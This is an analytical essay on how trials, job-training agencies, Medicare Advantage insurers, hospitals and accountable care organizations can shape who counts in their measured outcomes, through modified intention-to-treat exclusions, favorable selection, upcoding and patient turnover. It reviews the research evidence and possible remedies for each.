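In a clinical trial, intention-to-treat analysis should fix who counts at random assignment, but many trials report a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, in which the investigators define who counts. Abraha and Montedori (2010), in *Modified intention to treat reporting in randomised controlled trials*, found 475 such trials published up to the end of 2006. In four leading medical journals, the share of trials using the label rose from 0.3% in 1997 to 7.9% in 2006.

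"Modified intention-to-treat" had no settled meaning. In one trial, a patient counted after taking at least one dose of the drug, and in another only after six doses. Some trials required at least one measurement after treatment began. More than half of the 475 trials combined two or more kinds of conditions for counting a patient, and 22 gave no definition.

Some of these conditions are safer than others. One trial left out patients who turned out not to have *Helicobacter pylori*, the stomach bacterium under study. If a laboratory tests samples taken before assignment, and its staff don't know who got which treatment, the exclusions can't systematically favor either group. A six-dose minimum is much riskier because it removes patients who died or became too sick to continue after five doses, and the drug may have been the reason.

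In 80% of the trials, the investigators excluded at least one patient. Among those trials, the median share of patients excluded was 6%, and in a quarter of them it was 13% or more. Even 6% can matter if the patients excluded from one group did worse than those excluded from the other. Suppose a drug that does nothing is compared with a placebo, with 200 patients in each group, and 60 in each group get worse. The investigators then exclude 12 patients from each group. If all 12 from the drug group had got worse and none of the 12 from the placebo group had, the rates become 48 of 188 (26%) and 60 of 188 (32%). The drug now appears to prevent about a fifth of the bad outcomes. This is an extreme case, but a reader who sees only that each group lost 6% can't rule it out.

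Companies or other for-profit bodies funded 88% of the trials. Of the 352 that tested whether a treatment was better than the alternative, 77% found a significant benefit for the drug being tested. All 123 that tested whether a treatment was equivalent to another, or no worse, reached the conclusion their investigators hoped for. These figures look suspicious, but journals tend to publish successes anyway, and the survey has no comparison group of trials that counted everyone. It therefore shows how easily investigators could adjust the list, but not how often doing so changed a result.

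Some patients are excluded for a more innocent reason, because nobody knows what happened to them. A closed list of patients doesn't help if their outcomes are missing. Only 5% of the trials listed loss to follow-up as a reason for exclusion, but 41% required some later measurement, which leaves out many of the same people.

The possible error is easy to work out. If a share $m$ of a group is missing and a share $s$ of the rest succeeded, the success rate for the whole group lies somewhere between

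$$s(1-m) \quad \text{and} \quad s(1-m) + m.$$

Suppose two groups each lose 10% of their members, and the success rates among those who remain are 60% and 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 64% in the first group and from 45% to 55% in the second. The first group's apparent 10-point advantage could therefore be anything from a 19-point advantage to a 1-point disadvantage. Researchers usually narrow this range by making assumptions about the missing people. They commonly assume that each person's last recorded result still holds, but that would again let a service drop people without penalty.

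### Taking the list out of the service's hands

One reply is that these cases don't count against fixed cohorts themselves, because the evaluated party could still edit the list in all of them. The solution would be for someone else to keep the list. The several ways to do this all leave the service with some influence.

Automatic enrollment puts people on the list without a decision by the service. A school district could be scored on every child who lives there, and a training agency on everyone who gives a name at the front desk. This would have stopped JTPA agencies from waiting until an applicant had a job before opening a case. But some event has to trigger enrollment, and the service may be able to prevent that event. If the trigger is a visit to the desk, staff can discourage people from coming in. If it is living in the area, the list will include many people who never wanted the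 service.

Admission by lottery prevents a service from choosing among its applicants, as long as someone else runs the draw, but it doesn't control who applies. Suppose 15 of the 20 low scorers in the 100-person service never apply, perhaps because of a long form. A fair draw among the other 85 would produce a group averaging 7.7 instead of 7.0. The timing of the draw matters too. In the National JTPA Study, agencies accepted applicants as usual before the draw, so it couldn't correct for the people they had already turned away.

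Under guaranteed acceptance, a provider can't refuse anyone, and unlike a lottery, it doesn't turn people away by chance. It requires enough places for everyone, so it suits insurance better than training courses. But a provider can still make its service unattractive to the people it doesn't want, as Geruso and Layton found insurers doing with their drug coverage.

Outside records address the other half of the problem, finding out what happened to the people on the list. Training programs once telephoned people to ask about jobs. State wage records cover about 94% of workers, whether or not an agency stays in touch with them, but omit the self-employed, federal employees and the armed forces, among others. Under the Workforce Investment Act, if someone was missing from the records, local staff had 30 days to submit other evidence that the person was working. Staff therefore had a reason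 to look for jobs the records had missed, but not to confirm that someone was unemployed. GAO found that one area in Oregon gave its staff a sliding paper card, the "bean counter", that showed when to follow up with people so that the results would count.

Courty and Marschke suggest hiding the date as well. An outside body would check each person's employment on a random day within a fixed period, much as tax authorities choose whom to audit at random. An agency that didn't know the day would have to help people stay employed throughout the period. A long enough period would also make the exact closing date less important, though managers would wait longer for their results.

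Even under all of these controls, an agency could serve an easier group than the one the law was meant to help. Barnow and Smith describe research that divided entry to JTPA into stages, from eligibility to enrollment. Many people with fewer than 10 years of schooling never took part because they didn't know the program existed. The researchers thought staff had little or no control over this. But an agency that wanted easier cases could choose where to advertise, and enrollment rules wouldn't protect people who never heard about the program.

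## Can the party being scored change the data that correct its score?

In job training, agencies often controlled the list of people who counted. In Medicare Advantage, the government keeps the list, but insurers submit the diagnoses that help determine their payments. An insurer can therefore raise its profit without improving anyone's care, either by attracting people who cost less than their risk scores predict (favorable selection) or by recording more diagnoses for the members it already has.

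### Cheap for their score

Before 2004, insurers did best by enrolling healthy people, because Medicare's payments hardly varied with illness. That year CMS introduced a formula that pays much more for people with serious diagnoses. In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) argue that the formula gave insurers a new group to look for, seriously ill people who cost less than Medicare pays for them, because costs vary far more among sick people than among healthy ones. An insurer can gain at most about $3,500 on someone with a risk score of 0.5, because it can't gain more than Medicare pays. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, made the same point at a conference: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000". Among people with a score of 5, an insurer that could avoid the costliest tenth would gain more than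 $9,000 on average.

Their example has healthy people and two kinds of cancer patient, with all three groups equally common. An insurer must accept anyone who applies, but it can spend money on advertising or extra benefits that appeal to one group. Attracting a healthy person this way costs 1, and attracting either kind of cancer patient costs 2. The formula can't distinguish between the two kinds of cancer patient, so the insurer receives their average cost for each.

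| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Flat payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Risk-adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the flat payment, the insurer looks for healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. The adjusted payment leads the insurer to look for cancer patients in remission instead, and the government's overpayment rises to 3.5. The insurer's profit falls from 2 to 1.5 because it spends more on finding these patients.

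The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, risk adjustment lowers the overpayment from 3 to 2.5. In theory, a better formula can raise or lower the government's overpayment.

This was hard to test because insurers did not report what their members cost. Brown and colleagues used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare beneficiaries a year, linked to their medical claims, from 1994 to 2006. They found more than 1,500 cases in which someone left traditional Medicare for a private plan, and compared that person's costs in the year before the switch with the costs of people who stayed. They then checked whether the difference changed after 2003.

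| People who switched, compared with people who stayed | Before the new formula | Change afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $2,847 lower | $173 lower (could easily be chance) |
| Risk score | 0.305 lower | 0.106 higher |
| Yearly cost at the same risk score | About the same | $1,218 lower |

Private plans were now attracting people whose risk scores were higher but whose costs were about as low as before. The estimated changes in risk score and cost are not very precise, with standard errors of 0.061 and $604 respectively.

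The formula gave several cancers a single weight, although breast cancer cost about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2003, women in this payment category became more likely to join private plans, while men did not. Across the ten most common disease categories, people the formula overpaid for were more likely to switch to private plans, a pattern that was absent before insurers had a reason to care about the formula's errors. The formula also overpaid for Hispanic people with a history of heart failure, who cost $3,500 less than it paid. Brown and colleagues could not observe how insurers attracted the people it overpaid for, but they suspect targeted advertising.

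The effect on total overpayment is much less certain. By one rough calculation, the overpayment for new members was $1,500 to $2,000 higher than before, but the overpayment for the larger group who had joined earlier fell by about $700. A second method used death rates as a stand-in for cost, since the survey also recorded deaths among people in private plans. By this method, selection raised the overpayment by an estimated $317 per member per year. Including the government's across-the-board payment increases in those years brings the total increase to between $736 and $988.

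In a draft of the same paper, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011) reported that overpayments had risen and estimated them at $30 billion for 2006, nearly 8% of all Medicare spending. In the published version, they lead with the weaker conclusion that they found no evidence of a net reduction in overpayments. The evidence that insurers' members had come to cost less relative to their risk scores is stronger than the evidence that the government lost money by adjusting payments for risk.

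### Evidence that insurers stopped avoiding the sick

Other economists thought the same reform had worked. *How Much Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse 2015) used a much larger data set from 2001 to 2010 and found that favorable selection had fallen markedly. Park and colleagues summarize earlier work by the same group, which found that the difference in predicted spending between people who switched to private plans and people who stayed in traditional Medicare shrank by a factor of three between 2004 and 2008. The difference in their death rates halved over a decade. *New Risk-Adjustment System Was Associated With Reduced Favorable Selection In Medicare Advantage* (McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse 2012) found that members of private plans had become more like everyone else in their self-reported health and use of care.

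Both camps found that private plans enrolled people with higher risk scores after the reform, but they disagree about whether insurers offset this by choosing people who cost less to cover than others with the same score.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues' data end in 2006, when CMS was still blending the new formula with the old one, whereas Newhouse and colleagues followed the market for several years after the new formula took full effect. But Medicare also restricted when people could switch plans during those years, and Newhouse's group acknowledged that they could not easily separate the effect of this rule from that of the formula.

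The government had also raised its payments to private plans relative to costs. Leaving selection aside, it paid about 108% of what their members would have cost in traditional Medicare from 2004 to 2006, and 113% to 114% from 2007 to 2009. In the three-person example, raising every payment by a fifth would let an insurer earn 4.8 by enrolling one person of each kind without spending anything on searching, compared with 3.4 for finding someone in remission. Some of the later fall in selection may therefore have come from paying more for everyone, which is an expensive way to reduce selection.

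Park and colleagues tested both claims and found some support for each. Private plans became less likely to avoid costly people at entry, but costly members became more likely to leave, even compared with others whose records showed them to be equally sick. The plans had raised copayments most for services that unprofitable members tend to use, such as ambulances, home health care and hospital stays, and less for services such as outpatient X-rays. Members unhappy with these charges were more likely to leave. Park and colleagues estimate that this moved $5.2 billion in costs from insurers to the government between 2007 and 2009.

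This is the encouraged exit described earlier, achieved through prices. But Newhouse, Landrum and colleagues (2018), in *The Comparative Advantage of Medicare Advantage*, looked for selection through the design of services and found little. They compared how often the 100 most common diagnoses, or combinations of diagnoses, occurred in private plans and in traditional Medicare. This comparison could miss selection among people with the same diagnosis, the kind Brown and colleagues describe.

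Many researchers once thought that the 2004 formula had largely solved the problem. Researchers have since reopened the question because private plans have grown and their payments have come under closer scrutiny, according to *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*.

### Recording more diagnoses

An insurer can also raise the payments it receives by recording more diagnoses for the same members. In an example from MedPAC, Medicare would have paid $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. If his insurer also recorded vascular disease, the payment would have risen to $11,630, although the man and the care he needed were the same.

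Insurers find such diagnoses by sending people to assess members' health, combing through old medical charts, and paying doctors to fill in forms that list conditions a patient might have. Some insurers also own doctors' practices. In traditional Medicare, doctors earn money mostly for procedures, so they have little reason to record every condition.

A longer list of diagnoses doesn't prove upcoding, because members of private plans might really be sicker. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by using the average risk score of everyone in a county. When people switch from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county's average health stays the same, whoever switches. If its average risk score rises anyway, the increase must come from how private plans record illness. According to MedPAC's summary, the paper found that risk scores grew about 6% faster in private plans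 in the first year after people joined and about 2% faster in the second. The method works because, as with a fixed list, moving people between plans can't change who is in the average.

The extra diagnoses can distort a score even if they are correct. Suppose five people score 9, 9, 6, 4 and 2 on some measure of health. The last two have a recorded diagnosis, and the formula expects 3 from people with a diagnosis and 8 from everyone else. A doctor now finds that the person who scores 6 has a mild form of the disease.

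| | Without the diagnosis | With the diagnosis | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9, 9, 6 (average 8) | 4, 2 (average 3) | Average 6 |
| After | 9, 9 (average 9) | 6, 4, 2 (average 4) | Average 6 |

Both groups now have a higher average, though nobody's health has changed. The service appears to beat expectations by one point in each group, so its risk-adjusted score rises from 0 to 1. Both averages rise whenever someone moves from a group where they are below average to one where they are above average.

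Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) noticed this in cancer statistics and called it *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, after the comedian's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. New scans revealed small tumors that had spread unseen, so doctors moved some patients from an early stage to a later one. Survival rates rose in every stage, even though reclassifying patients did not change their prospects.

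If everyone used the better test, analysts could refit the formula and expect 9 and 4 instead of 8 and 3. The service would then score 0 again. The distortion lasts only while the service's records of illness are more thorough than the records analysts used to fit the formula. Medicare builds this difference into its payments, because CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare's sparser records and applies them to the fuller records of private plans.

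### Fourteen percent, or $76 billion

MedPAC estimated in March 2026 that the government would pay private plans 14%, or $76 billion, more that year than their members would have cost in traditional Medicare. It attributed $57 billion to favorable selection and $22 billion to coding intensity. Without these two effects, private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

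MedPAC estimates selection by comparing the earlier spending of people who switched to private plans with what their risk scores predicted. It then adjusts for how the difference changes as members age, die or leave, and extends the result to people who joined in other ways. It estimates that private plan members in 2023 would have cost 9% less in traditional Medicare than their risk scores predicted. Better care or fuller coding by the insurer cannot explain this difference, because the comparison uses spending from before people joined.

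MedPAC found favorable selection even among people with high risk scores. Insurers could cause this by seeking out people who cost less than their scores predict, but it could also happen because such people prefer private plans. The finding therefore does not show that insurers chose them.

To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex and Medicaid status are about equally sick on average in private Medicare plans and traditional Medicare. It attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to how the two systems record illness. It projects that private plans' scores will be about 10% too high in 2026, or about 4% too high after the 5.9% cut that CMS already applies.

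Insurers and their supporters dispute these figures, arguing that private plans record illnesses that traditional Medicare misses and that finding them early is part of good care. Critics also object that CMS's projections of traditional Medicare spending include people who have only hospital coverage, who cannot join private plans. MedPAC agrees that CMS should leave these people out. But when MedPAC recalculated the comparison without them, the result changed by no more than one percentage point in every year from 2016 to 2023 except the two most affected by the pandemic.

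The argument about fuller records is harder to settle. MedPAC cites a study using laboratory data that found obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Another found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Together, the studies suggest that members of private plans are not much sicker in these respects. They can't show that the insurers' diagnoses are false, because doctors in traditional Medicare may be leaving real ones out. The government overpays in either case. When doctors in traditional Medicare leave out a diagnosis, the formula attributes the cost of treating it to other conditions and to age, so insurers receive that money as well as the payment for the diagnosis.

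MedPAC's projections have also been too high. In 2025 it expected that year's payments to be 20% above traditional Medicare, but it has since lowered the figure to 17%, mainly because coding had grown more slowly than it assumed. Selection is now the larger part of the estimate and has been much steadier than coding, at 9% to 11% every year since 2015.

Insurers' bids offer a check on the total. Before any correction, the bids for 2026 imply that private plans provide medical care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. MedPAC's corrections for selection and coding reduce this to 18%. Three recent studies put the savings between 12% and 16%, so a correction seems necessary, and the true one may be slightly larger than MedPAC's.

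CMS has the power to cut risk scores by more than 5.9%, the minimum that Congress requires, but has never used it. A cut of 9.3% would remove the average effect of coding in 2026, but it would be unfair to insurers that code modestly. In 2024, about half of the insurers in MedPAC's analysis, covering 16% of members, gained less from coding than the 5.9% cut took away, so they lost money because of other companies' coding. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

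Differences in how plans record diagnoses affect competition because plans that bid below a ceiling receive part of the gap to spend on extra benefits, and a higher risk score raises the ceiling. In MedPAC's example, two ordinary plans have members who cost the same, but one records more diagnoses, which gives it a risk score of 1.03 compared with its rival's 0.97. It can offer extra benefits worth $52 a month, while the rival can offer $15. A third plan records diagnoses as the rival does but has the top quality rating, and can offer only $49.

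### A formula with fewer diagnoses to inflate

Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in its current formula, which was meant to reduce the effect of coding. The formula dropped some diagnoses that private plans recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did. One was angina pectoris, which the plans that coded most heavily recorded 2.5 times as often. Private plans had also recorded diabetes with complications unusually often and uncomplicated diabetes unusually rarely. CMS therefore gave the different forms of diabetes the same weight, so an insurer no longer gains by describing a member's diabetes as more severe.

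Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied the new and old formulas to 2021 data and found that risk scores were 5.8% lower under the new one, with large differences between insurers. In MedPAC's data for 2024, the new formula generally reduced coding intensity most among the insurers that coded most heavily. But three insurers that had all coded nearly 15% above traditional Medicare under the old formula were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% above it under the new one.

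Insurers may learn to exploit the new formula too. CMS removed some heavily coded diagnoses between 2014 and 2016, which reduced coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points, but by 2023 private plans' risk scores were 17% too high before the required cut. In its projection for 2026, MedPAC assumes slower growth than in the past and makes no explicit allowance for insurers adapting.

In January 2026 CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses that insurers took from chart reviews and had not linked to a particular visit. The proposal would address how insurers find diagnoses, while the new formula changes which diagnoses earn them money.

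### Surgeons and star ratings

Risk-adjusted scores can have similar effects when the reward is reputation. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick each hospital's or surgeon's patients were. A surgeon who could see that a patient was sicker than the record showed had a reason not to operate.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared older patients in these states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards were first published. They looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as everyone who had bypass surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. After publication, bypass operations went to healthier patients. Patients were also better matched with hospitals, one of the benefits supporters had hoped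 for. But overall, care became more expensive and outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

Other evidence from New York is more favorable. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*, found that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster in New York than nationally, with no sign that patients increasingly had to leave the state for surgery. But the fall in deaths could reflect which patients were selected for surgery, so the result for everyone with a heart attack is more informative.

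Hospitals also supplied the data used to adjust their scores. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that New York hospitals reported several risk factors much more often once the state began using them. The recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease, for example, more than doubled in two years. Some of the increase probably came from better record-keeping, but it lowered hospitals' adjusted death rates whether or not their surgeons had improved.

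Medicare rates private plans from one to five stars and pays more to those with high ratings. These bonuses will cost about $16 billion in 2026, by MedPAC's estimate, and 64% of members are in plans that receive one. Fioretti and Wang (2022), in *Performance Pay in Insurance Markets*, found that highly rated insurers responded to the bonuses by varying their premiums between counties to attract healthier members. This worked because the ratings did not adequately adjust for members' health. As a result, people in the least healthy counties had less access to cheap, highly rated plans.

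Insurers also found they could raise their ratings by merging contracts. Medicare gives one rating to each contract, which can cover several plans. When an insurer merged a low-rated contract into a high-rated one, all the members counted under the higher rating, although their care had not changed. In 2018 Congress required a merged contract's rating to reflect the average of the original contracts' ratings, weighted by the number of members in each.

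### Audits, exclusions and sharing the cost

CMS audits the diagnoses insurers report by looking for each one in the medical records of a sample of members. How much this deters upcoding depends on how much money CMS can recover. Suppose an audit of 200 members finds $100,000 in payments for diagnoses without evidence, and the insurer has 50,000 members under the same contract. The insurer repays $100,000 if CMS can recover only what it found, but $25 million if CMS can extrapolate from the sample. A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in September 2025.

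Even a perfect audit would miss much of the problem. It would catch invented diagnoses, but not true ones that an insurer found by searching charts and that traditional Medicare would never have recorded. It also wouldn't detect favorable selection, because the records of people who cost less than their risk scores predict can be entirely accurate.

Dropping the diagnoses that insurers inflate most easily reduces the reward for recording false or previously overlooked ones, but it also makes it more profitable to avoid people who really have those conditions. If CMS stopped paying extra for vascular disease, no insurer could earn $3,620 by recording it for the 80-year-old man, but insurers would have a reason to avoid a man whose disease really did add $3,620 to his costs. Refitting the formula would recover some of the money through other weights, but would spread that money across people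 with and without the disease.

MedPAC has also recommended that the formula use two years of records, so that a condition counts even if a doctor omits it one year, and ignore diagnoses that come only from health risk assessments. CMS could then correct any remaining difference, with larger cuts for insurers that code more.

Updating the weights more often may not help with selection because, as Brown and colleagues point out, CMS estimates them from people who remain in traditional Medicare. If private plans attract the cheapest people with a disease, the average cost of those who remain goes up, and the next version of the formula will pay even more for that disease. They suggest that if patients with a particular disease start leaving traditional Medicare for private plans, the payment for that disease is probably too high and CMS could lower it.

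The economist Joseph Newhouse has long argued for a different solution, most fully in *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers* (1996). Under his mixed payment, the government pays part of each person's predicted cost, $\hat{Y}$, and reimburses part of the actual cost, $C$. If it reimburses a share $s$, the insurer's margin is

$$(1-s)\hat{Y} + sC - C = (1-s)(\hat{Y} - C).$$

When people cost less than predicted, the insurer now keeps only a fraction $1-s$ of the difference. In the three-person example, finding a cancer patient in remission brings in 3.5 more than the patient's care costs, and the search costs 2. If the government reimburses three-sevenths of actual costs, or about 43%, the gain falls to 2, which only covers the cost of the search. The loss on a patient in treatment also falls from 3.5 to 2. The mixed payment also weakens the incentive to upcode, since recording vascular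 disease in the 80-year-old man would bring in about $2,070 instead of $3,620.

This arrangement weakens the incentive to avoid waste. An insurer that saves a dollar by preventing an unnecessary scan would keep 57 cents instead of all of it. If private plans do provide care for 18% less than traditional Medicare, as MedPAC's figures imply, some of that saving might disappear. Newhouse thought the trade was worthwhile because paying only the predicted cost is an extreme. An insurer that bears the full cost of every patient has the strongest reason to be efficient, but also the strongest reason to avoid patients who will cost more than predicted.

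A mixed payment also requires accurate figures for actual costs, which would again come from the insurer. Many insurers now own clinics and doctors' practices, and MedPAC notes that they can already make profits look like medical expenses by paying those businesses more. If the government reimbursed 43% of the cost of care, an insurer that paid its own clinic an extra $100 would collect $43 from the government, while the $100 stayed within the company.

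## How can selection be told from ordinary turnover?

MedPAC's estimate of favorable selection doesn't show whether insurers cause it, and the same uncertainty applies to most services. People move, change doctors and drop out of courses for reasons unrelated to any service's score, and those who leave often differ from those who stay. A funder that mistakes this turnover for selection may punish a service that did nothing wrong or pay for an unnecessary remedy.

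### Savings that disappeared

An accountable care organization (ACO) is a group of medical practices that earns a bonus if its Medicare patients cost less than a benchmark. In the early years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program, which began in 2012, the bonus was usually half the difference. Each year Medicare assigned patients to the ACO if its practices had given them more primary care than any other provider. Patients could therefore leave an ACO by getting more of their primary care from another provider.

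An ACO could earn a bonus by treating patients more efficiently or by losing expensive ones. In 2019, Markovitz and colleagues tried to separate these two effects using about 97 million quarterly records from a 20% sample of people in traditional Medicare from 2008 to 2014. They first compared ACO patients with others, adjusting for patient characteristics and trends over time, and found that ACO patients appeared to cost $118 less per quarter.

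They then used an instrumental variable, which changes a person's chance of being in a program but affects the outcome in no other way. Their instrument was the share of nearby clinicians who had joined an ACO. Suppose 40% of patients are in ACOs in areas where many clinicians joined, compared with 10% in areas where few did. If average spending across *all* patients is $30 lower where many joined, the additional 30% of patients in ACOs must account for the difference, so they saved an average of $100 each. An ACO that only pushes a costly patient to a nearby practice doesn't lower the area's average, so this method doesn't count the move as savings.

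The savings disappeared under this method. The estimate was a $5 increase per quarter, with a 95% confidence interval from a $51 saving to a $62 increase.

Markovitz and colleagues also looked at hip fractures, which an ACO probably can't do much to prevent in a year or two. The first method showed fewer fractures among ACO patients, a sign that the patients were different, while the second showed no clear difference. Departing clinicians seemed to explain the change in patients, since clinicians at the 99th percentile of cost had a 30.4% chance of leaving the program, compared with 13.8% for those at the median.

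### The same departures elsewhere

McWilliams, Zaslavsky and colleagues replied in *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* that these departures are weak evidence of selection without a comparison group, because costly patients and their doctors might move around just as much where nobody earns a bonus. McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues (2019) tested this in a longer paper with the same title by applying the same rules to large medical groups outside the program.

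| | ACOs | Large groups outside |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the top tenth of risk scores who left within a year | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Patients in the second-lowest tenth who left | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| Average risk score, patients who left minus those who stayed | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Average risk score of doctors' patients, doctors who left minus those who stayed | 0.029 | 0.026 |

The sickest patients left more often in both columns, and by almost the same amount. Sick people see more doctors, so the doctor who gives them the most care changes more often.

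This undermines the argument that departures show selection, but it doesn't rule selection out. An ACO could shed patients who cost more than their risk scores predict while its exit rates by risk score looked normal. Comparing deciles also provides little information about the costliest 1% of clinicians.

A second check is whether the patients who remained became healthier relative to other local patients, as they should have if ACOs were shedding sick patients. Their average risk score, about 1.23, changed by no more than 0.02 relative to local patients. Sick people can leave at a high rate without changing the average, because some of those who stay get sicker and new patients arrive.

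### How much of the saving was real?

The $118 estimate was probably too high. It amounts to 5% of spending, while an earlier evaluation of the same years had found savings of about 1.1%. McWilliams and colleagues point out that the model behind it didn't control for lasting differences between providers, so its estimate could include a gap that existed before the program began. Another model in the same study, which controlled for those differences and kept each ACO's list of practices fixed, estimated savings of $66. Much of the apparent selection therefore came from the weaker model, or from changes in the list of practices, for which Medicare adjusted the benchmark anyway.

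They also doubt the instrument. It measures participation around each patient's doctor, so it can change when a patient moves to a new doctor, which is the behavior under study. It also implies that ACOs that joined in 2013 and 2014 raised spending by $588 to $1,276 per patient per year, which is hard to believe. And it gives the most weight to places where large hospital systems joined, though earlier studies had found no significant savings at such ACOs.

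Even if the instrument is sound, its result counts strongly against savings of $118 but can't distinguish a small saving from none. The interval runs from a $51 saving to a $62 increase, and a saving of 1.1%, about $26 a quarter, falls well inside it.

In their evaluation, McWilliams and colleagues used a form of intention-to-treat analysis. They listed each ACO's practices when it entered the program and kept counting every practice on the list, even if it or the whole ACO later left. By 2015, ACOs that had joined in 2012 were saving $302 per patient per year, or about 3%, and those that had joined in 2013 were saving $139. The 2014 group showed no clear saving. After paying the bonuses, Medicare saved $358 million over three years.

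Markovitz and colleagues have good evidence that costly clinicians left more often and that a careless comparison exaggerates the savings. They don't have good evidence that ACOs drove anyone out. The evidence that early entrants achieved modest savings is stronger, but practices volunteered for the program, and a fixed list of practices doesn't stop them from losing patients.

### Why not fix the list of patients?

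McWilliams and colleagues also assigned patients to the practices they had used in 2009 and followed them wherever they went. The savings looked similar, but spending appeared to rise significantly when the researchers applied the method to large groups that had never joined the program, treating them as if they had joined in 2013. The program could not have caused that rise, so the method itself must have produced it.

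Nobody had drawn the two lists at random. Independent practices, for example, tend to cost Medicare less than hospital-owned ones, which charge more. Over the years, some patients on a list drawn from independent practices will switch to hospital-owned ones. None can make the opposite switch, because they all started at independent practices. These patients' costs therefore rise relative to those of their neighbors, whatever the practices do.

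Following only people who appear both before and after the program began causes a different problem. Average spending per patient in each year's sample rose by 4% from 2009 to 2015, but it rose by 26% among people observed at both ends of the period. These people had to survive until 2015, and by then many were close to serious illness or death. The yearly samples always included some patients in that condition, so their average rose much more slowly.

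The way a list is defined can also skew who is on it. *Proportion of Racial Minority Patients and Patients With Low Socioeconomic Status* (Lee, Polsky and colleagues, 2020) notes that studies counting anyone who was *ever* in an ACO tend to find no savings. Costly patients switch doctors more often, which gives them more chances to be in an ACO at least once, so such a list may include a disproportionate number of them.

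With random assignment, both lists would drift in the same way, so the drift would cancel out. Without it, following people after they leave is still worthwhile, but the evaluator needs a comparison list drawn up by the same rule. Testing the method on groups under no incentive can then show whether it produces false effects.

Lee and colleagues tested for another kind of selection, in which physician groups serve fewer disadvantaged patients after joining an ACO. They followed 76,717 groups from 2010 to 2016 and compared those that joined with those that didn't. Overall, joining had no clear effect on the share of patients who were Black or who had Medicaid as well as Medicare. In small practices, the share with Medicaid fell by 0.3 percentage points. That drop is unlikely to be chance, but it is small given that these patients made up roughly an eighth of ACO patients.

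### New rules, stronger temptations

ACOs may have selected little because they had little to gain from it. If an ACO dropped an expensive practice, Medicare lowered its benchmark to match. It could not exclude individual doctors from a practice it kept, though it could try to have them bill through a different practice. Unlike private Medicare plans, it could not set benefits in ways that might deter costly patients.

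In 2017 Medicare began to base benchmarks partly on average spending in the region. A redesign called Pathways to Success sped up this change and required ACOs to take on the risk of losses sooner. Suppose a practice has always cost $9,000 per patient in a region where the average is $10,000. If the benchmark is the practice's own past spending, an ACO that adds the practice earns nothing from it until the practice's costs fall. If the benchmark is $9,500, halfway between the two figures, the practice appears to save $500 per patient without changing anything.

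McWilliams and colleagues expected selecting practices to be easier than selecting patients. An ACO only has to change its list of practices, and a practice with low spending one year will probably have low spending the next. They also saw a possible benefit, since other practices might become more efficient to attract ACOs. But all these studies use data from before 2017, so their reassuring results are weak evidence of how ACOs behave under the new rules.

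### How much did choosing trainees raise placement rates?

Critics of the job training program JTPA suspected that its high placement rates, the share of trainees who found jobs, came largely from choosing trainees who would find work easily. In *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) estimated that Tennessee's placement rate of 71% would have been about 62% if agencies had drawn trainees at random from everyone eligible. By this estimate, selection added about nine percentage points, which is worth correcting for but less than some critics had suggested.

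An earlier version, *Reality or Illusion* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1992), compares 9,109 adults who enrolled in 1987 with 1,335 eligible Tennesseans from national household surveys. It estimates how each characteristic affected a person's chance of taking part and, separately, a trainee's chance of getting a job. People without a high school diploma were harder to place, and they made up 73% of those eligible but only 36% of trainees, which looks like cream skimming. Mothers on welfare were also harder to place, but they were *more* likely to take part than similar people who were not on welfare.

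The 1992 version estimated a larger drop in the placement rate, from 69.4% to 56.7%. More than a third of the drop came from the shortage of trainees in cities, where 62% of eligible people lived but only 24% of trainees did. Trainees in cities were less likely to find jobs, so a random draw would have lowered the placement rate. But this shortage came mainly from how the state's training places were distributed across areas, not from local agencies choosing among their applicants.

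Both versions assume that, without selection, the people served would be a random draw from the eligible population. They therefore count everyone who stayed away, including people who never applied, as someone the agency passed over.

### Where eligible people dropped out

Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, addressed this by splitting entry into stages. A person's chance of taking part is

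$$P(\text{eligible}) \times P(\text{aware}) \times P(\text{accepted}) \times P(\text{enrolls}),$$

where each probability after the first applies only to people who got through the stage before. Application and acceptance count as one stage, because the data didn't separate them. Staff had no control over eligibility and little over awareness, but a good deal over the last two stages.

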